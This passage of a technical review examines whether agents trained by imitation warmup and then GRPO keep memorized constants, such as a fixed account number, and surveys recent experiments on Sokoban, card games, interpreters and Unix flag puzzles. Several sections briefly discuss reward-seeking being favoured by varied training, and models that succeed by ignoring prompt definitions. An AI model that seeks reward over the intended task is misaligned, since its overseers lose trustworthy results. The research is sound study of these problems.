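In the remaining groups, all eight rollouts receive the same reward because they all fail, or all succeed when the account is A-1042. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of size G has identical rewards with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ, as *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, at least 83.2 percent of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. The export agent's success rate is far outside that range. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the region of near-zero success the "dead zone".

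When a reading rollout is sampled, it has a large effect. In GRPO with division by the standard deviation, one success among eight gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven failures gets −0.38. *Max Out GRPO Signal* omits that division, so its advantages are +0.875 and −0.125. The 7.7 percent is the same either way, because it depends only on sampling.

Reflection AI's equation gives a rough estimate of the delay. If g stays constant, the speed of change is proportional to π(1 − π), which is about 25 times smaller at a reading rate of 0.01 than at 0.5. By this equation, an agent that starts at 0.001 needs about nine times as long to reach 0.5 as one that starts at 0.01. For much of that time its success rate would stay just above 5 percent, so a developer might reasonably conclude that the run had failed.

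For simplicity, the calculation assumes that rollouts are independent, that reading always succeeds, and that an agent that does not read always writes A-1042. It also assumes that nothing else in the prompt identifies the account. If the prompt gave a different server name for each of the 20 accounts, the agent could memorize the account number for each name and write the correct one without reading.

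A long warmup can make the sampling problem worse. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that at the worst point of training, 85 percent of GRPO groups produced no gradient, which left the policy effectively frozen.

One response is to discard uninformative groups and sample more, as DAPO, a variant of GRPO, does. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes this and several other remedies. For the export agent, this resampling would require generating about 14 groups for every useful one at a reading rate of 0.01, and more than 130 at a rate of 0.001.

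Another response is to add the missing behavior to the warmup. Reflection AI did this when it wanted Beam to decline questions it could not answer. The model hardly ever declined, so reinforcement learning had little to strengthen. The developers added demonstrations to the warmup, about two thirds of them abstentions, and then dropped any reinforcement learning question on which all 16 sampled responses earned the same reward.

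### PoisonedDoors and the imitation gap

The worry that a warmup can leave reinforcement learning with nothing to find is older than language-model agents. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) illustrated it with a small game called PoisonedDoors.

An agent faces N doors. The first has a combination lock whose code never changes, and opening it is worth +1. The other doors are unlocked. In each episode, one of them, chosen at random, is worth +2 and the rest are worth −2. An agent that cannot tell which door is worth +2 should learn the code and always use the first door.

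In the demonstrations, the expert knows where the good door is and always walks straight through it. An agent that imitates the expert without knowing this learns to pick an unlocked door at random. It never touches the lock, because the expert never does. Its expected reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), or about −0.67 with four doors.

Weihs and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning after this warmup is strictly worse than reinforcement learning without it. The agent first has to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance, and finding a long code that way is practically impossible. They define the imitation gap as the difference between the expert's policy and what the student learns from it, and prove that an ideal imitator averages the expert's actions over everything the student cannot observe.

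The export demonstrations as described do not have this problem, since the agent can see the account number in a tool's reply. A small change would introduce it. If the stronger model that made the recordings had the number in its private instructions and never called `list_accounts()`, the student would have no way to read the number. A student that averages the expert's actions would then produce A-1042 every time if the data had one account, and each number one time in 20 if it had 20 accounts. In either case, the student would never have practiced the lookup, which corresponds to the combination lock.

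The comparison has limits. A pretrained language model can usually guess that a tool called `list_accounts` is worth trying, but nobody can guess a long random code. Weihs and colleagues also worked with small agents in grid worlds and simulated buildings, and they acknowledge that imitation followed by reinforcement learning often works remarkably well. Their own method adjusts the balance between imitation and reward during training, imitating the expert where the student's observations are enough to reproduce the expert's action and relying on reward elsewhere. Across thirteen tasks, including PoisonedDoors, it outperformed imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone and the two in sequence.

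### Which strategies spread

PoisonedDoors is about a good strategy that warmup makes hard to find. Several papers from 2026 ask the broader question of which traits become more common during reinforcement learning when the reward does not mention them. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, answer it with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

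ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs]

T is the average level of a trait, s is a response's score on that trait, and ω is the factor by which an update multiplies the response's probability. For a trait visible in the text, such as writing A-1042, a given response's score never changes, so the second term is zero. The trait then spreads only if the update favors responses that have it. If every response contains A-1042, the covariance is zero and T cannot change. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any update. Soubki and colleagues state that it accounts for changes between checkpoints but does not forecast a whole run.

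One test of this view used a model with half a billion parameters that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included a suggested answer from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. After training, the models were given wrong suggestions. They followed almost all of them in one of three runs at 50 percent, two of three at 75 percent and two of three at 90 percent, but in none of the runs at 10 or 25 percent. A control model trained without suggestions learned the arithmetic and answered 99 percent of the questions correctly.

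The 50 percent run counts against a strict version of the view. Following the suggestion failed on half the training questions, so the reward did penalize it, yet it spread anyway. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time beats guessing, which is probably why the model began following it before it could do the sums. To spread, a shortcut may only need to be right more often than whatever the agent would otherwise do. If A-1042 were correct in half of the training tasks and the agent often misread tool replies, recalling it could become more common in the same way.

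This experiment had no imitation warmup, and the model relied on the wrong part of its prompt, the suggestion, rather than on memory. A second experiment comes closer to testing a neutral trait. Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 20 GRPO updates and tracked 15 features, which are recurring patterns in its internal activity. The five features that had no correlation with reward at the start stayed near their original levels overall, though some shifted temporarily.

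Varying the training tasks changes which traits correlate with reward. In Cheng and colleagues' model, the policy's behavior on a new prompt depends on how much that prompt resembles each training prompt. Each strategy has a total, which is the sum of the new prompt's resemblance to the training prompts on which that strategy works. As the KL penalty approaches zero, only the strategies with the highest total remain, and they keep their original odds relative to one another.

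In the fixed sandbox, reading and recalling succeed on the same prompts, so they tie, and the 99:1 odds carry over to a customer's machine, where recalling fails. If even one training prompt has a different account number, and the customer's prompt resembles it, reading has the higher total and recalling should disappear. This result is idealized because it assumes that training follows the exact gradient for as long as necessary, which leaves out the sampling problem that makes a rare strategy hard to find. The same model also predicts poor results from long warmups, because SFT run to convergence removes every strategy the demonstrations did not support.

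*Physics of RL* includes a behavior's starting probability in its toy model of reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will earn reward. Reward-seeking is useful in many environments but may be rare at first. In the toy model, more diverse training can compensate for a lower starting probability, and the boundary between success and failure is close to a straight line on a log-log plot of the two. If the same holds for the export task, an agent that rarely reads would need more varied accounts than one that reads fairly often.

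Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, proposes a general framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, for the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across environments. The likely reason is that a habit specific to one environment is reinforced only by rollouts in that environment, which become fewer as variety increases, while a general strategy is reinforced by rollouts in all of them. Reading an account number is a general strategy in this sense, but so is reward-seeking, so variety has a drawback for developers who worry about reward-seeking.

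### What could still dislodge a memorized value

A real training run is unlikely to match these derivations exactly, and each difference gives a memorized value some chance of disappearing. The simplest difference is sampling noise. A group may contain one rollout that reads the number, and that rollout may succeed or fail for unrelated reasons, such as a mistyped directory. The update then slightly shifts the odds of reading the number, and these shifts can add up over thousands of updates. In the hint experiment, runs with identical settings ended at opposite extremes, which suggests that luck can matter a lot.

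But noise doesn't favor reading. In the simplest models of population genetics, a neutral variant that starts in 1 percent of a population has a 1 percent chance of eventually taking over, and otherwise dies out. GRPO differs from those models in many ways, but a rare habit is probably more likely to die out than to take over there too.

An entropy bonus is a more deliberate push. It adds a reward, with weight τ, for keeping the policy's choices varied. The optimum then becomes

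q ∝ p₀^(β/(β+τ)) · exp(R / (β + τ))

When the rewards are equal, the bonus shrinks the log-odds by the factor β/(β + τ). Odds of 99:1 fall to about 10:1 if τ equals β, and to 1:1 if there is no KL penalty. This could help a great deal, but only if reading and recalling produce different text. When both produce A-1042 after the same lookup, the bonus doesn't affect the choice between them. Instead, it makes the agent more likely to try other account numbers, which fail in the sandbox.

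A similar limit probably applies to RL-ZVP, which *EP-GRPO* describes. RL-ZVP uses the entropy of each token to keep learning from groups with identical rewards. An account number that the agent writes with probability 0.99 has very little entropy, whether or not the agent read it.

The most serious objection is that the calculation of zero net push treats each context separately, but a language model uses the same weights in all of them, so an update on one task can change its behavior on another. Reflection AI saw this happen with Beam. Some of its training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and after training on them, it began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. The developers had to add penalties to stop this.

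The same effect could help an export agent. If the agent also trains on other tools whose identifiers do change, reward for reading those identifiers might teach it to read account numbers too, even though A-1042 never fails. Such transfer might also explain why Chu and colleagues' model improved on card values that its training never included.

However, the direction of transfer is hard to predict. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems with the same algorithm. On many tasks outside mathematics, one model improved while the other got worse.

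## The view that uniform demonstrations are the cause

Lin and colleagues argue that a model copies a constant because its demonstrations never varied it, and that ordinary SFT teaches the model to read the value when the demonstrations do vary it. The two views above disagree about what reinforcement learning does with memorized details, but both assume that imitation leaves them behind, which Lin and colleagues dispute. If they are right, developers could keep the imitation warmup and change only the demonstrations they record.

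The SFT loss suggests why variety should matter. Suppose the export agent ignores the reply to `list_accounts()` and writes the account number from memory. The best it can do is give each number the probability with which it occurs in the demonstrations. Treating the number as one token, its loss there can't fall below the entropy of the account numbers:

H = − Σₐ p(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the share of demonstrations that use account a. If they all use A-1042, H is zero and ignoring the reply does not increase the loss. With two equally common accounts H is 0.69, and with 20 it is 3.0, while an agent that reads the reply can still get its loss close to zero. The variety has to be substantial, though. If a second account appears in only 1 percent of the demonstrations, H is about 0.06, and the model gains little by learning to read the reply.

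### Fixed prompts in Sokoban and a card game

Lin and colleagues tested the idea on two games. One was Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid. All 3,981 demonstrations used the move names up, down, left and right, but the test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols and stated what each one meant. The other was General Points, the card game that Chu and colleagues used. Face cards always counted as 10 in its 10,000 demonstrations, but as 5 or 7 in some test prompts. These low values avoid the unfamiliar arithmetic in Chu and colleagues' test.

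During SFT, Lin and colleagues tracked how many responses were valid, meaning that a response used the permitted moves or the stated card values, whether or not it solved the puzzle. Validity started high and then fell rapidly for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, staying at a moderate level only for Qwen in the card game. The models could follow the prompt's definitions at first but lost that ability because they were trained on fixed prompts.

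To find out what the models did instead, they built a "fake" version of each game. The prompt gives new definitions, but the scoring program accepts only the old ones, so a model can succeed only by ignoring the new definitions. After SFT on fixed prompts, Qwen solved 93 percent of the fake Sokoban puzzles and Llama 90 percent, almost as many as with ordinary prompts. Llama also solved 68 percent of the fake card hands by counting face cards as 10. Qwen solved only 1 percent of those, so its errors in the card game must have another cause.

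The move names are part of the interface, but the card value is much like a memorized account number, because the model writes the constant from the demonstrations even though its prompt gives a different value. The experiment tracks this constant only through SFT.

### What varied prompts restored

For the varied Sokoban data, Lin and colleagues drew four random words for each example and stated in the prompt which move each word meant. For the card game, they used several sets of face-card values, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9. They also tried demonstrations with written reasoning, which they sampled from a Qwen3-8B model and filtered for correct answers. The table gives success rates in percent, first for Qwen and then for Llama.

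| Test | Fixed prompts, answers only | Varied prompts, answers only | Fixed prompts, with reasoning | Varied prompts, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, ordinary moves | 98, 92 | 91, 91 | 100, 99 | 100, 99 |
| Sokoban, letters | 0, 0 | 92, 89 | 73, 32 | 97, 95 |
| Sokoban, numbers | 0, 0 | 89, 91 | 80, 43 | 98, 95 |
| Sokoban, symbols | 0, 0 | 84, 85 | 22, 21 | 100, 99 |
| Cards, face cards 10 | 61, 71 | 78, 82 | 95, 96 | 96, 97 |
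| Cards, face cards 5 | 23, 0 | 71, 64 | 90, 91 | 93, 93 |
| Cards, face cards 11, 12, 13 | 6, 0 | 7, 6 | 86, 86 | 89, 89 |

With varied prompts, success in both fake games fell to zero. Lin and colleagues describe training on face-card values from 7 to 10, so a value of 5 was probably new to the models, but they still handled it well. They seem to have learned to read the value rather than just choose among a few memorized ones.

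The last row uses Chu and colleagues' changed rule. Varied prompts barely helped on that rule, although the same models usually gave correct answers with a value of 5. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from arithmetic with unfamiliar numbers, and demonstrations with reasoning fixed most of it.

The results with written reasoning do not fit this view well, however. In the card game, models that saw only fixed prompts but learned from written reasoning scored 90 and 91 percent when face cards counted as 5, so fixed prompts alone were not enough to create the habit. Perhaps writing out the steps gave the models practice in restating the card values before using them. Reasoning helped less in Sokoban, where Llama still solved 32 percent of the fake puzzles.

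Lin and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and penalized the model for moving away from its original weights. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved between 48 and 67 percent of the renamed Sokoban puzzles, but its score on ordinary ones fell from 92 to 77 percent. In the card game, neither model scored above 27 percent with this penalty or a KL penalty when face cards counted as 5 or 7. All these figures may be somewhat too high, because the researchers picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves, at least for the main comparison.

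### How common a method must be

Varying a constant makes demonstrations less uniform, and so does including more ways of solving the same problem. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, prove a theorem about how common a method must be in the demonstrations for SFT to learn it.

In their model, each question has K correct methods, and the prompt contains a cue for each one. One method dominates the demonstrations and the others are rare. The learner is a one-layer transformer that already associates each cue with its answer, so training only has to teach it which cues to attend to. At test time the prompt contains a single cue, and only the matching method works. If p is that method's share of the demonstrations for the question, then after one large training step:

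- if p ≥ 1/log K, the probability of a wrong answer is at most of order 1/K³
- if p ≤ 1/K, the probability of a correct answer is at most one half

The theorem does not settle the cases between its two thresholds. It holds for large K, but as a rough illustration, at K = 1,000 SFT succeeds for methods with a share above about 14 percent and fails for those below 0.1 percent. Because the shares add up to one, at most six methods can be above the upper threshold, so the guarantee of success cannot cover all the methods when there are many.

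Reinforcement learning does well on every method in the same model, with an error of order 1/K³. But it starts from zero weights, which favor no cue, and every correct method earns the same reward. The theorem doesn't include a warmup that favors one method. Its result is consistent with the argument that equal rewards preserve the starting odds, since those odds are equal here. Training also follows the exact gradient, so it doesn't depend on sampling to find a rare method.

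Hou and colleagues tested the practical claim by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and measuring its average score on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse than reinforcement learning, whether the solutions came from a larger model or from the model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. SFT came close with about 39,000 correct solutions, the number used in reinforcement learning. It matched reinforcement learning after they added about 98,000 incorrect attempts to match the total number of rollouts. SFT on a mixture of 90 percent reinforcement-learned model data and 10 percent larger-model data beat reinforcement learning.

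The larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and the models trained on them used those methods more often. This result is only loosely connected to the theorem, because the theorem depends on a method's share of the data, while the experiments count a method as covered once it appears 100 times. Collecting more solutions from the same source raises the count but not necessarily the share.

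The best SFT model also learned mostly from text written by a model trained with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues' reasoning demonstrations came from such a model too, a Qwen3-8B teacher they had first trained on each game with reinforcement learning. These results are therefore poor evidence that imitation can work without any reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues' varied Sokoban answers do not have this problem, because a search algorithm produced them.

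The theorem is only a rough analogy for the export agent, because it assumes that different methods produce different answers. In the sandbox, reading and recalling both produce A-1042, so nobody can tell what share of the demonstrations shows reading.

### Agents trained on one kind of interpreter

The surrounding software can also behave the same way in every demonstration. In *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act by writing Python code. A persistent interpreter keeps the agent's variables between turns, while a stateless one deletes them after every turn.

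In May and colleagues' main task, the agent inspects items with hidden weights and values and picks a valuable set within a weight limit. A stronger model solved the same 1,000 training tasks with a persistent interpreter and with a stateless one. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-8B on the persistent recordings and another on the stateless recordings, then tested both copies with both interpreters. They also limited the agent's tool calls per turn. Scores are percentages of the best possible value, averaged over 25 tasks.

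| Recordings used in training | Calls per turn | Persistent at test | Stateless at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 80 | 77 | 61 |
| Stateless | 80 | 23 | 51 |
| Persistent | 25 | 66 | 7 |
| Stateless | 25 | 12 | 26 |

Each copy did better with the interpreter it had trained on. With 80 calls per turn, the persistent-trained agent could usually inspect everything in one turn, so losing its variables mainly made it less efficient. It used 4.4 times as many tokens as with the persistent interpreter, and in 3.8 turns per task it referred to a variable that no longer existed. With 25 calls per turn, the limit interrupted the inspection, the interpreter deleted the partial record, and the agent started again. It made 681 inspection calls per task but inspected only about 26 different items.

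The persistent-trained agent's prompt included an explanation of whether variables would survive, a list of those currently available and examples suited to the interpreter. This was therefore not a case of an agent absorbing an unstated fact about where its demonstrations were made. The agent had the information it needed but often acted as if the old rule applied, much like the Sokoban models that kept writing "up".

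The habit also persisted after the problem that exposed it was fixed. May and colleagues preserved the variables whenever the call limit cut a turn short. The agent then stopped referring to missing variables after an interruption, but it recovered only 17 percent of the lost quality and restarted as often as before. When they also told it which variables had survived, it restarted less often but scored no better.

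The stateless-trained agent's result is harder to explain. It scored 51 percent with a stateless interpreter and 23 percent with a persistent one, even though the persistent interpreter removes nothing the agent had in training. The unfamiliar instructions may have confused it. Its training recordings were also about 2.3 times as long as the persistent ones, and 117 of the 1,000 showed signs of being cut to fit.

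The study tracks a way of working rather than a literal value, and it ends after SFT. It also doesn't train an agent on a mixture of both interpreters, so it shows that agents come to depend on uniform conditions but not that variety would prevent this. *Harness Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a different remedy for the same problem, which is to recover the runtime's rules by replaying demonstrations and train the model directly on those rules.

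### Adding altered trajectories to the demonstrations

PAFT, short for perturbation-augmented fine-tuning, does test a mixture. Lv and colleagues designed it to fix the failures of the SFT agent in their OpenAgent tests. By default, 30 percent of the training data consists of trajectories altered in one of three ways:

- **Unexpected feedback.** A tool's reply announces, for example, that a value is out of date or that another tool has replaced it, and the demonstration continues with a corrected call.
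- **Fatal errors.** A necessary tool fails, no alternative exists, and the demonstration ends with a refusal to answer.
- **New names and descriptions.** Another model rewords the tools' names and documentation or adds small changes to them.

The table shows the agent's results after 800 steps of SFT. The first three result columns show the change in accuracy relative to the unaltered test, in percent, and the last shows the percentage of unsolvable tasks that the agent refused.

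| Alterations in training | Familiar tool forbidden | Error names a replacement tool | Tool order reversed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| All three | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Unexpected feedback only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Fatal errors only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| New names and descriptions only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |

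The drop on the forbidden-tool test shrank from 50.4 to 4.1 percent. The 50.4 percent figure matches the OpenAgent result for the adult ticket price tool, which was the worst result among the three tools. The starting drops on the next two tests do not match the OpenAgent results, so the size of those two improvements is uncertain.

The ablation suggests that agents learn to attend mainly to whatever varies in the training data. Demonstrations of fatal errors taught the agent to refuse but improved its results on the other tests only a little. New names and descriptions helped most on the forbidden tool test, where the agent has to read the description instead of trusting the name. Altering 30 percent of the data gave slightly better results on all four tests than altering 20 or 40 percent.

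Two of the alterations closely resemble the tests on which they improve scores. The agent practiced with messages about replacement tools and with fatal errors, then faced more of both in the tests, although Lv and colleagues generated the alterations without using the test variations. The forbidden-tool result is better evidence of general reading, but the benefit disappeared with further training. The PAFT agent scored 28.6 percent above its baseline on that test after 200 steps and 4.1 percent below it after 800.

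None of PAFT's alterations gives the agent a new value that it must read before its first call. The agent sees an updated value only in a reply, after it has used the old one. PAFT therefore does not directly test whether varied demonstrations would stop an agent from writing A-1042.

### Variety in larger agents

Developers of larger models have reached similar conclusions about the scaffold, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and runs its tool calls. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) states that training with a single tool-call template often leads to overfitting, and that adding templates consistently made the model more robust to new formats. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the model's abilities carried over well across eight scaffold configurations and links this to varied training data, though the link is only a correlation.

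MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* reports that varying the tools in training was not enough, because performance still fell sharply when the company switched to a different scaffold. The company concluded that the prompts, the tools' replies, and the environment, including its files, must vary too. This fits the PAFT ablation, and it makes the remedy more demanding, since developers must anticipate everything that might change.

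The most direct counterevidence is in *DCAS* (2026), which compares coding agents across scaffolds. Every fine-tuned model did worse on at least one scaffold it had not trained on, while the base models varied less. One model trained on varied trajectories in several formats still depended on the conventions it had learned. *DCAS* concludes that mixing scaffolds in the training data is not enough. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) attributes more of the problem to the training method, because it found that separate SFT stages made a 1.5-billion-parameter model more likely to overfit to a format.

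All these results concern the interface. Memorized account numbers may be easier to fix than a scaffold's conventions, because developers can list them much more easily and replace them in their recordings.

### When reinforcement learning follows

Varied demonstrations can prevent a habit, at least in small tasks, but these experiments do not show what reinforcement learning does to a habit that has already formed. Lv and colleagues did not follow PAFT with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues did run GRPO, but after a warmup of only ten steps of SFT on demonstrations with reasoning. Afterwards, Qwen solved 90 percent of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, 55 to 76 percent of the renamed ones, and none of the fake ones. Ten steps were probably too few for a habit to form, so GRPO had little to remove.

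*DIVE* (2026) uses varied tools in both SFT and the reinforcement learning that follows. This is a sensible recipe, but separating the effects of the two stages would require runs that varied the tools in only one of them.

Suppose the export agent is trained on varied demonstrations in which the demonstrator got the account number from a tool's reply, not from hidden instructions. Suppose also that the agent learns to read the number 99 times out of 100. If reinforcement learning then uses a single sandbox and doesn't penalize tool calls, reading the number and reciting it from memory earn equal rewards, so the agent should keep reading it at about the same rate.

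## Evidence from agents trained with warmup and then reinforcement learning

That prediction for the export agent comes from theory, as does the matching prediction that an agent that recites A-1042 after warmup will keep reciting it. An experiment could test both in an environment where a literal value from the demonstrations has changed and the agent can read the new one. It would count how often the agent writes the old value after warmup and again after reinforcement learning. No study or training report published by early December 2026 appears to have done this.

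Several studies trained agents with imitation warmup and then reinforcement learning, but they did not track the memorized detail itself, which direct evidence would require. Those that tracked a specific behavior, such as how often the agent calls a tool, provide indirect evidence. Results from those that report only overall scores are merely compatible with persistence, because a surviving detail is one of several possible explanations for the scores.

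### A short warmup on Unix puzzles

*unix-ctf* (Bradway, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the simplest comparison, between reinforcement learning with and without a warmup. It uses puzzles for agents that work at a Linux command line. Each puzzle hides a short string, called a flag, in a fresh container (an isolated practice system), and the agent must find the flag and submit it. The puzzle generator can hide flags in 155 ways. It puts eight flags in each training container so that the rollouts in a GRPO group rarely all earn the same reward.

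Two GRPO runs started from Qwen3-8B, one from the unmodified model and the other after a warmup on 492 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Haiku. The warmup took about 92 updates and was meant only to teach the output style and the format of tool calls. Both runs used 40 batches of 64 rollouts and no KL penalty.

| Test | Untrained model | GRPO only | Warmup, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 held-out hiding techniques, 225 trials | 11.6% | 27.6% | 43.6% |
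| InterCode-CTF, 100 puzzles from an outside source | 23% | 32% | 23% |
| InterCode-Bash, 60 command-line tasks, average reward | 0.536 | 0.581 | 0.469 |

The warmed-up agent did better on new puzzles from the same generator but worse on both outside tests. Its training reward peaked at 27.0, compared with 1.45 for the other run, so a developer choosing by training reward would have picked the agent that did worse on the outside tests.

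We would expect this pattern if the warmup taught details that help in the generator's containers but hurt elsewhere, and GRPO left them in place. But the paper gives no scores for the warmed-up model before GRPO, so the agent may have lost its ability outside those containers in either stage. GRPO could plausibly have caused the loss. The run without a warmup got so little reward that it probably had few successes to reinforce, while the warmed-up run had plenty and so had more opportunity to specialize in the generator's containers. In that case, the warmup may have hurt performance elsewhere only by giving GRPO enough successes to reinforce.

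The reversal could also be chance. If we treat the puzzles as independent samples, a gap of nine in a hundred is about 1.4 standard errors, whereas the 16-point lead on the held-out techniques is about 3.6. Bradway and colleagues trained each variant with one random seed. The agents rank in the same order on InterCode-Bash, but one of the three components of its reward was zero on every task for every agent.

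The lead on held-out techniques has a different problem, which is that Bradway and colleagues kept those 15 techniques out of GRPO but do not say whether they also kept them out of the 492 warmup attempts. In a sample attempt printed in the appendix, Haiku solves a puzzle that uses one of the 15. On another of the techniques, the warmed-up agent solved 20 of 30 puzzles in an average of 5.0 turns, while the untrained model solved 8 in an average of 10.5. Bradway and colleagues think this speed is consistent with the agent recognizing the type of puzzle. If the agent had seen that type in its demonstrations, part of its lead would come from a technique, rather than a literal value, that it memorized in warmup and kept through 40 batches of GRPO.

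The puzzles contain some literal values that an agent could follow. The flag changes every time, and the generator picks its directory from a list of five, but other names stay the same within a planting script. In one printed example, the agent always has to inspect a file called `decoy.txt`. Every training flag also begins with `flag{`, while the outside flags printed in the paper begin with `picoCTF{`. One of the generator's reference solutions ends by filtering the output for the training prefix, and an agent that did the same would discard a correct outside flag.

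Counting such filters after warmup and again after GRPO would come close to the missing experiment. Because both runs used the `flag{` prefix throughout GRPO, telling which stage created the habit would require the count after warmup. The paper reports only scores, which are compatible with the survival of memorized details but don't establish it. Bradway and colleagues leave the cause open and advise developers to experiment with the data for a format warmup.

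### Varied values in both stages

The puzzle generator varied its flags but left many names unchanged. Normann and colleagues, whose security agent also works through a Linux command line, randomized values in both training stages and validated on separate ones. They also removed the final benchmark's own values from the training generators and scanned every demonstration for any that remained.

Qwen3 4B received a warmup on 2,000 demonstrations, then reinforcement learning with a method similar to GRPO. The final benchmark has 12 scenarios, and each agent tried each one ten times. A round is one call to the model plus any tools it uses in that call. The success rate within 20 rounds rose from 40.8 percent for the original model to 79.2 percent after warmup and 93.3 percent after reinforcement learning.

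The final agent failed eight times, all in one scenario of a type that the developers had left out of training. It succeeded every time in the ten scenarios with new values but a type it had seen in training. An agent that could only repeat its training values would have failed in those ten, so two-stage training can produce an agent that handles unfamiliar values.

It is less clear that the variety was responsible. Normann and colleagues did not train a second agent on fixed values, and the original model may already have been able to read such values from its observations. The agent could also have recited some values and still succeeded within 20 rounds, by trying a remembered name, seeing it fail and then looking up the right one. The result is compatible with the view that uniform demonstrations cause memorization, but does not establish it.

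Their experiment with hidden solutions concerns a different risk, the imitation gap that Weihs and colleagues described. In half of the warmup designs, the teacher saw a reference solution that the student would never have. The developers later deleted the solution from the demonstrations, but the teacher's actions could still depend on it. The table shows the students' success on 500 validation runs after warmup.

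| Reasoning kept in the demonstrations | Teacher saw the solution | Teacher saw only what the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4% | 56.4% |
| Short rewrite | 60.2% | 58.2% |
| Full | 65.2% | 73.2% |

With full reasoning, the better-informed teacher produced a student that was 8 points worse. The values varied between demonstrations, so an export agent trained this way could not have settled on one account number, but it could have learned to write a number before finding the correct one.

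Normann and colleagues offer the broader explanation that the uninformed teacher had to explore and recover from mistakes, and the student benefited from seeing this. The informed teacher's demonstrations were also shorter. With short reasoning, the difference was 2 points in the other direction, which is well within the noise. The experiment is compatible with the imitation gap, but it doesn't show whether the gap's effects survive reinforcement learning, because only the best of the six students went on to that stage.

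### Similar scores after warmup, different agents after reinforcement learning

Researchers can test whether a warmup has lasting effects by varying it and keeping the reinforcement learning stage the same. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) did this by changing which tokens count towards the SFT loss. Normally only the agent's own actions count. They also counted the terminal's output, so the model also learned to predict what each command would print.

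Both versions used the same 50,000 recordings and then received the same 135 steps of GRPO on 2,392 tasks. The two tests, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 command-line tasks) and aider-polyglot (225 code-editing tasks), did not overlap with the training tasks. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of tasks solved after warmup and then after GRPO.

| Model and test | Loss on actions only | Loss on actions and replies |
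|---|---|---|
| 4B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt | 4.5, then 5.6 | 4.4, then 7.2 |
| 8B, Terminal-Bench, one attempt | 9.2, then 12.3 | 7.9, then 11.0 |
| 8B, Terminal-Bench, best of 16 attempts | 24.7, then 23.6 | 22.5, then 27.0 |
| 4B, aider-polyglot, one attempt | 1.4, then 9.7 | 1.0, then 13.9 |

The two 4-billion-parameter models were nearly equal after warmup and clearly different after identical reinforcement learning. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained on replies stayed behind the other on single attempts but overtook it with several. The error estimates cover variation between attempts at a task but not between training runs, so some of these gaps may be due to chance. Still, the warmups evidently left differences that were not visible in the benchmark scores and that persisted through GRPO.

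Zhang and colleagues then compared the two trained policies' entropy, or uncertainty about the next token, over the course of a command. The policies were about equally certain of the first few tokens, but the one trained on replies was less certain later on, where commands usually contain arguments, flags and paths. Raising the other policy's sampling temperature until its overall entropy matched did not close the performance gap, so extra randomness alone did not explain the advantage of the policy trained on replies.

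An account number or an output directory would appear in this part of a command, so the study is some of the most relevant indirect evidence. But entropy doesn't show whether an agent read the number or recited it from memory, since the agent can be equally certain either way. The extra uncertainty that Zhang and colleagues found helps an agent try several settings until one works, which is a different skill from copying the one correct value.

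Training the export agent on replies could encourage it to memorize the account number. In an ordinary demonstration, the model has already seen the number by the time it reaches the `export` call, but it has to predict the reply to `list_accounts()` before the number has appeared. In a sandbox with one account, it can only do so by memorizing the number. Chan and colleagues' question about where Kaitlyn lives gave their model the same kind of incentive to memorize. Remembering a tool's usual reply does not necessarily make an agent ignore the actual one, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

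Two other studies varied how much the demonstrations used tools. In *PRIOR* (2026), three copies of a model learned from demonstrations with low, medium or high numbers of tool calls, then went through the same reinforcement learning. Afterward, among rollouts that used tools, the three copies still ranked in the same order by number of calls. They did not keep that order in how often they started using tools.

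The three copies ended with similar accuracy when tools were available. However, the medium and high copies did worse with tools than without them, while the low copy did about equally well either way. *PRIOR* concludes that a habit is less likely to survive if it is poorly matched to success. That agrees with the theory, but the remaining gap between accuracy with and without tools suggests that reinforcement learning had not fully taught the medium and high copies to avoid using their tools, even though doing so could have raised their reward.

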